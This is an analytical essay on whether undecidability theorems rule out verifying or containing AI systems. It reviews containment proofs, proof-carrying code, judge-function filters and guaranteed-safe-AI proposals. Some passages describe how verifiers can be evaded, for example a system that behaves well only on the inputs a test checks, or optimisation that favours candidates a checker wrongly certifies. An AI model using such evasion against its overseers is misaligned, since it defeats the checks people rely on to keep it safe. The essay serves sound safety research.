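Rice's theorem and the undecidability of halting are statements about all programs, so applying them to a particular AI system requires a further premise. Recent papers still argue from undecidability. *Ethics Integration in CS Theory Courses* (2026) proposes teaching students that, by Rice's theorem, guarantees of "aligned" behaviour can never be total. Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2026), in *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, use the theorems of Gödel and Turing to argue that any sufficiently expressive AI will behave in undecidable ways. Bistagne, in *Proving Computational Hardness of Verifying Alignment Desirata*, proposes to reduce a form of the halting problem to testing whether a black-box agent will ever betray us, but says this concerns only the worst case.

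### From halting to harm

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues give the best-known version of this argument in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021). They consider a procedure that would decide whether a program $R$, given an input $D$, will harm humans.

1. Take any Turing machine $T$ and any input $I$.
2. Write a program, HaltHarm, that runs $T$ on $I$ and afterwards runs a fixed routine that harms humans.
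3. While $T$ runs, it has no contact with the outside world, so only the routine can do harm. HaltHarm is therefore harmful exactly if $T$ halts on $I$.
4. A procedure that decided harm for every program and input would thus decide halting, which is impossible.

The proof is sound, and it covers all pairs of a program and an input. HaltHarm is the same program for every $T$ and $I$, which it receives as input. So even one fixed program can have an undecidable harm problem if it runs whatever it is given and then acts on the result.

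To apply this to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligent machine can simulate every Turing machine, that its inputs include everything a Turing machine could receive, and that its language contains the harmful routine. They conclude that containment is incomputable. By their definition, a control strategy contains the machine if it stops the machine whenever there is reason to predict harm "and allows it otherwise". A cautious controller that stops every harmful run and some harmless ones doesn't meet this definition, although it would protect people just as well. Stopping every run would be safe but would prevent the machine from doing any useful work. The theorem doesn't establish how much useful work a cautious controller could allow, which is the practical question.

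Even if a system can simulate any Turing machine, we may also still be able to prove some things about it. For example, a program might run any Turing machine it receives and print the result, if there is one. No algorithm can decide for every input whether this program will print anything. But we can prove from its code that it never deletes a file, because it contains no instruction that does so and the simulated machine can't reach the disk. A participant in the forum discussion *nonsentient optimizers* similarly argues that a programmer who can't predict a chess program's moves can probably still prove that they will all be legal.

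Alfonseca and colleagues also maintain that deciding harm requires simulating the program. Simulation isn't always necessary, since termination provers and the window method for Turing machines can settle questions about infinite runs without running the program in full.

In discussing the Busy Beaver problem, they mention about 40 five-state machines that nobody had yet settled, and infer that a superintelligent machine must be even harder to judge. All the five-state machines now have proofs, though some six-state ones look out of reach. But the Busy Beaver project had to settle *every* machine of a given size, whereas an AI developer can skip any design that is too hard to analyze.

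Unlike its 2016 preprint, *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, the 2021 paper allows for approximate solutions, with an "arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate" in the best case. The two works it cites don't establish this for programs in general. Köhler, Schindelhauer and Ziegler found a positive lower bound on the error share in some languages, and Calude and Dumitrescu give nearly all the weight to a few programs. For Turing machines with a one-way tape, the error share does go to zero, so whether the concession is right depends on the reference distribution.

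The press release was headed *We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines* (Max Planck Society). This claim is broader than the theorem, which doesn't show that any particular machine would be impossible to control.

### Two replies that run together

There are two common replies to such arguments. The *typical-case reply* is that most programs are easy to decide, so undecidability seldom matters. The *chosen-program reply* is that a developer needs only one program with a proof of safety and can ignore all the others.

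A commenter on the forum post *design implement and verify* gives both replies. The post applies Rice's theorem to the question of whether an AI is friendly, and the commenter objects that the same reasoning would rule out calculators. Suppose a program takes two whole numbers $a$ and $b$, runs some Turing machine for $a$ steps, and returns $a+b-1$ if the machine has halted by then and $a+b$ if it hasn't. The program adds correctly exactly if the machine never halts, so no algorithm can decide for every program whether it adds. The commenter's chosen-program reply is that someone building a calculator only has to find one program that does. The commenter's typical-case reply is that verification is possible if we accept a verifier that occasionally outputs "I don't know", provided it does so only on contrived problems that don't come up in real life.

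*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, relies mainly on the chosen-program reply. CSER points out that Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. CSER also gives the typical-case reply, writing that a program whose outcome is unpredictable in principle "takes deliberate effort". That is too strong. Nobody designed Antihydra, the six-state machine with a Collatz-like halting problem, which turned up in a list of all six-state machines. Unsettled machines are very rare on that list, so the weaker claim that people seldom run into one by accident still holds.

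Alfonseca and colleagues also anticipate the typical-case reply. They note that we run apps on our phones without proof, confident that we haven't hit one of the "troublesome cases". They doubt that the same confidence is justified for a superintelligence, which is a reasonable doubt about the reference distribution.

The difference between the replies is one of quantifiers. Rice's theorem rules out the statement

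$$\exists V\ \forall p:\ V \text{ correctly decides whether } p \text{ is safe}.$$

The developer needs

$$\exists p\ \exists \pi:\ p \text{ is useful and } \pi \text{ proves that } p \text{ is safe}.$$

The second statement doesn't involve density, and it can be true even when almost no program has a proof. For example, typed lambda terms are extremely rare when variables add nothing to a term's size, but every one of them halts, and a programmer can choose to write only those. An answer in the forum thread *Rice's Theorem says that AIs can't determine much* mentions languages such as Coq and Idris in this context. Coq accepts only functions that it can recognise as terminating. Conversely, a verifier that settles 99.9999% of all programs doesn't help a developer whose one useful design is among the rest.

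The chosen-program reply assumes that some system is both useful enough and provable. Alfonseca and colleagues reject this, arguing that restricted classes of programs can't be of use here because a superintelligence dealing with epidemics or climate change will be written in a Turing-complete language and take the state of the world as its input. CSER answers that engineers could build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary subroutines, and that the problems we want solved aren't arbitrary either. Neither position has been proved, but CSER's seems more plausible on the narrow point about languages, because Coq can't express an unrestricted interpreter for all programs but can express one that stops after $10^{30}$ steps, and nobody would wait longer than that.

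In *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, Fox (2024) concludes that Rice's theorem can't in general settle whether a trait, such as being contained or moral, is decidable for an arbitrary machine. Restricting the class of machines can make an undecidable question decidable. In the extreme case, where every machine in the class has the trait, the answer is always "yes".

### Building systems that always halt

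*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) uses a diagonal argument to show that no algorithm can verify arbitrary AI systems. It concludes that alignment should come from a system's architecture. A developer starts with a finite set of components that provably have the desired property, and combines them only by operations that provably preserve it. Infinitely many systems can be built this way, and all of them have the property.

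Melo and colleagues assume a *judge function* $J(i, o)$, which outputs "true" if $o$ is an acceptable output for the input $i$. A feedforward network always finishes, so one could check it by trying every input, but a text of 1,000 eight-bit characters already allows about $10^{2408}$ inputs. They therefore propose a filter:

1. Run the network on $i$ to obtain $o$.
2. Compute $J(i, o)$.
3. If the result is "true", release $o$. Otherwise release a substitute output that the judge accepts.

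The combined system satisfies the judge on every input, whatever the network computes, so nobody has to verify the network or ask whether it is typical.

The filter works only if the system and the judge both finish running, but an agent may call its model in a loop that never ends. Melo and colleagues therefore propose giving the agent a counter that forces it into a final state, or into a set of perhaps 32 final states, few enough for experts to examine one by one.

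They also suggest subtracting a penalty from the utility function that grows with time, so that the penalty for continuing eventually exceeds any reward. This is a much weaker safeguard than a counter, because it stops the system only if the system maximises that utility. Whether an AI pursues the objective its developers specified is the problem the paper sets out to solve.

Melo and colleagues acknowledge that halting isn't alignment, that a decidable question may take too long to decide, and that defining the judge is the main practical difficulty. Their claim that guaranteed halting makes other properties decidable is true if input length is limited, as in their network example, but not in general. For example, suppose a program receives a number $n$, runs a Turing machine $T$ for $n$ steps, and does something harmful if $T$ has halted by then. The program halts on every input, but it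 is harmless on all of them exactly if $T$ never halts. A judge that considers one output at a time could also approve a thousand small bank transfers that together empty an account, so a judge for an agent would need to consider the history.

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, replies that finiteness helps only with a fixed system. Exhaustive search can in principle check any one finite configuration, but an AI that rewrites itself would need a guarantee for every configuration it might turn into. By Trakhtenbrot's theorem, no algorithm can list all the logical sentences that hold in every finite structure. But this is again a result about arbitrary sentences, and some particular sentences can be proved for all finite structures. For example, a short induction proves that every finite queue has a last member.

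Gumbau Mezquita also models self-modification as an operation that turns each program into its successor, proves that for some such operations no algorithm can decide which programs stay safe, and infers that lasting certification is possible only for systems whose behaviour has stopped changing. This doesn't follow, as a small example (not from the literature) shows. Call a program safe if it answers every whole-number input and never answers 7. Let each modification produce a program that answers 0 on input 0 and, on any larger input $n$, gives the old program's answer to $n-1$, but with 5 changed to 7. No algorithm can decide for every safe program whether it stays safe after the change, because none can decide whether a safe program ever answers 5. But suppose we start with the program that answers 1 on input 0 and 0 on all other inputs. After $t$ changes it answers 1 on input $t$ and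 0 elsewhere, so its behaviour never stops changing, yet we can prove that it always stays safe.

### Running only what comes with a proof

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) propose a policy based on the chosen-program reply. They want powerful hardware to run only code that comes with a valid formal proof that it meets a stated specification. They would let an AI write the code and the proof, but not the program that checks the proof. George Necula proposed this kind of software, known as *proof-carrying code*, in 1998.

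The checker only has to decide whether a given text is a valid proof, not whether code is safe, so Rice's theorem is no obstacle here. It rejects safe code that lacks a proof. A checker for MetaMath, a system for formal mathematics, is only 300 lines long and takes time proportional to the length of the proof. A very simple program can therefore supervise a very capable one if the capable one has to supply the proofs. This weakens another of Gumbau Mezquita's arguments, that any adequate supervisor of a general AI must be a general AI too and so need its own supervisor. As Gumbau Mezquita points out, though, the AI can't take safe actions whose proofs are too long.

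Finding a proof is much harder than checking it, since the number of candidate proofs grows exponentially with proof length. Tegmark and Omohundro point out that splitting a proof into parts greatly reduces the search. Two searches through $2^{20}$ candidates each cover about two million in total, while one search through $2^{40}$ covers about a trillion. They expected AI to become good at such searches, and the proofs that AI systems found for Busy Beaver machines in 2026 partly support this expectation.

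Tegmark and Omohundro also expect that the deployed programs will generally not be neural networks, because they consider the inner workings of networks too messy to verify. A network would discover an algorithm, and then that network, or another AI studying its weights, would rewrite the algorithm as ordinary code. They argue that this needn't reduce performance, because the strength of neural networks lies in how they learn, not in how they run. This remains a conjecture for anything like a large language model. They also worry that an AI may need human-level intelligence before it can put its knowledge into code, and that by then it may be too late.

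Their argument that this is the *only* safe path relies on Gödel's completeness theorem, which establishes that a statement true in every model of some axioms can be proved from them. They argue that because computers have finitely many states, a safety property without a proof must have a violation, and a capable adversary may find it. This is right in principle for a fixed finite machine, because a list of all its states would serve as a proof of any safety property that holds. But that proof could be far too long to write down, so failing to find one is poor evidence of a flaw.

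David Dalrymple and colleagues describe a wider family of approaches in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). Their framework has three parts: a model of how the AI affects the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that provides evidence that, according to the model, the AI meets the specification. Above certain levels of risk, they would require the developer to show that the AI is safe. A regulator would then never have to work out whether an arbitrary program is safe.

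*Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) applies the idea to parts of systems built around language models, using certificates with machine-checked proofs. One certificate concerns how sensitive a text's numerical representation is to edits. It is never wrong, but it applies only if a certain inequality holds, which in tests was the case for 98–100% of long paragraphs and only 20–30% of short adversarial queries. So a guarantee that covers nearly all of one population can fail to cover most of another, and an attacker may use the second.

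### What the proof is about

A proof shows that a program meets a specification, but both may be a poor match for what people care about. Tegmark and Omohundro want humans to write the specifications, with help from AI, and suggest starting with easy ones, such as requiring that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials. They also imagine DNA synthesis machines that make only molecules proven safe. Such a proof would need a formal model of what a molecule does in a human body, and no existing model is close to complete. Their list of open problems includes bounding the errors that arise when a computation represents a physical system.

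Fox treats stating our wishes precisely as a separate problem, which comes after deciding what we want and before making sure that machines do it. Fox quotes Bertrand Russell's remark that everything is vague to a degree we don't realise until we try to make it precise. Roman Yampolskiy's *On Controllability of AI* (2020) cites the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's worry that a safety proof, which relies on a model of the world, may lose its relevance when physicists revise their theories.

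These objections would stand even if every question about programs were decidable, so no result about typical programs can resolve them. They seem to be the more serious obstacle to guaranteed safety. A strict proof checker may make good specifications more important, because a system under pressure to achieve a goal can no longer break the written rule and is left with whatever the rule fails to forbid.

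### Where the typical-case reply fails

The typical-case reply assumes that the system is like a random draw from a population in which most instances are easy. Optimisation can make this assumption false. Suppose a checker wrongly certifies one candidate in a million, and a developer searches through a billion candidates and keeps the certified one with the highest score. About a thousand of the candidates will be wrongly certified, and if breaking the rule being checked raises the score, the developer may well end up with one of them.

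A partial decider never wrongly certifies a system, so however hard a developer searches for one that passes, the worst outcome is that the best candidates get no verdict. If the checker can err, the same search also favours systems that it wrongly approves. For systems chosen by optimisation, a checker that never errs but often gives no answer may therefore be better than one that is right 99.9999% of the time.

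Although programs that defeat a verifier are rare, an adversary can write one on purpose. *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (2025) uses the diagonal argument to build, for any accurate AI verifier, a program with a certain property that the verifier can't confirm. The paper also shows that for any well-calibrated verifier that makes random choices and always stops, there is a program that provably halts with a probability of at least 99%, but on which the verifier always abstains.

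A verifier that only tests behaviour is even easier to evade. Gumbau Mezquita considers verifiers that examine finitely many inputs at each stage and approve a system that passes. Anyone who knows which inputs those are can build a system that behaves well on them and badly on all others. This argument doesn't apply to a proof about the code, which can cover infinitely many inputs.

These constructions do little to weaken the chosen-program reply. A developer who runs only formally verified programs would refuse the adversary's program, and would lose at most a harmless program that nobody needed.

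The typical-case reply also fails when a rare failure is unacceptable. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) contrasts mainstream AI research, which aims at good average performance, with safety research, which has to bound the worst outcomes. It considers the 0.1% of cases that a system fails more informative than a score of 99.9%. A system that handles a billion requests a day and fails on one in a million fails a thousand times a day. Density results for halting don't address this problem, because they measure a proportion of programs, while this failure rate is a proportion of one program's inputs. A typical program may be easy to analyse, and the analysis may show that it fails on one input in a million.

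In contrast to the typical-case reply, *The Alignment Trap* (2025) claims that, under general conditions, any impossibility result for perfect safety also applies to safety with a small margin of error. This claim can't hold for every kind of error. If the margin is the share of programs on which a verifier may fail, the halting problem for machines with a one-way tape is a counterexample, because no algorithm decides it exactly, yet the share of programs left undecided goes to zero. If the margin is the share of inputs on which one system may misbehave, a filter like that of Melo and colleagues can reduce that share to zero for any property that a judge function can check.
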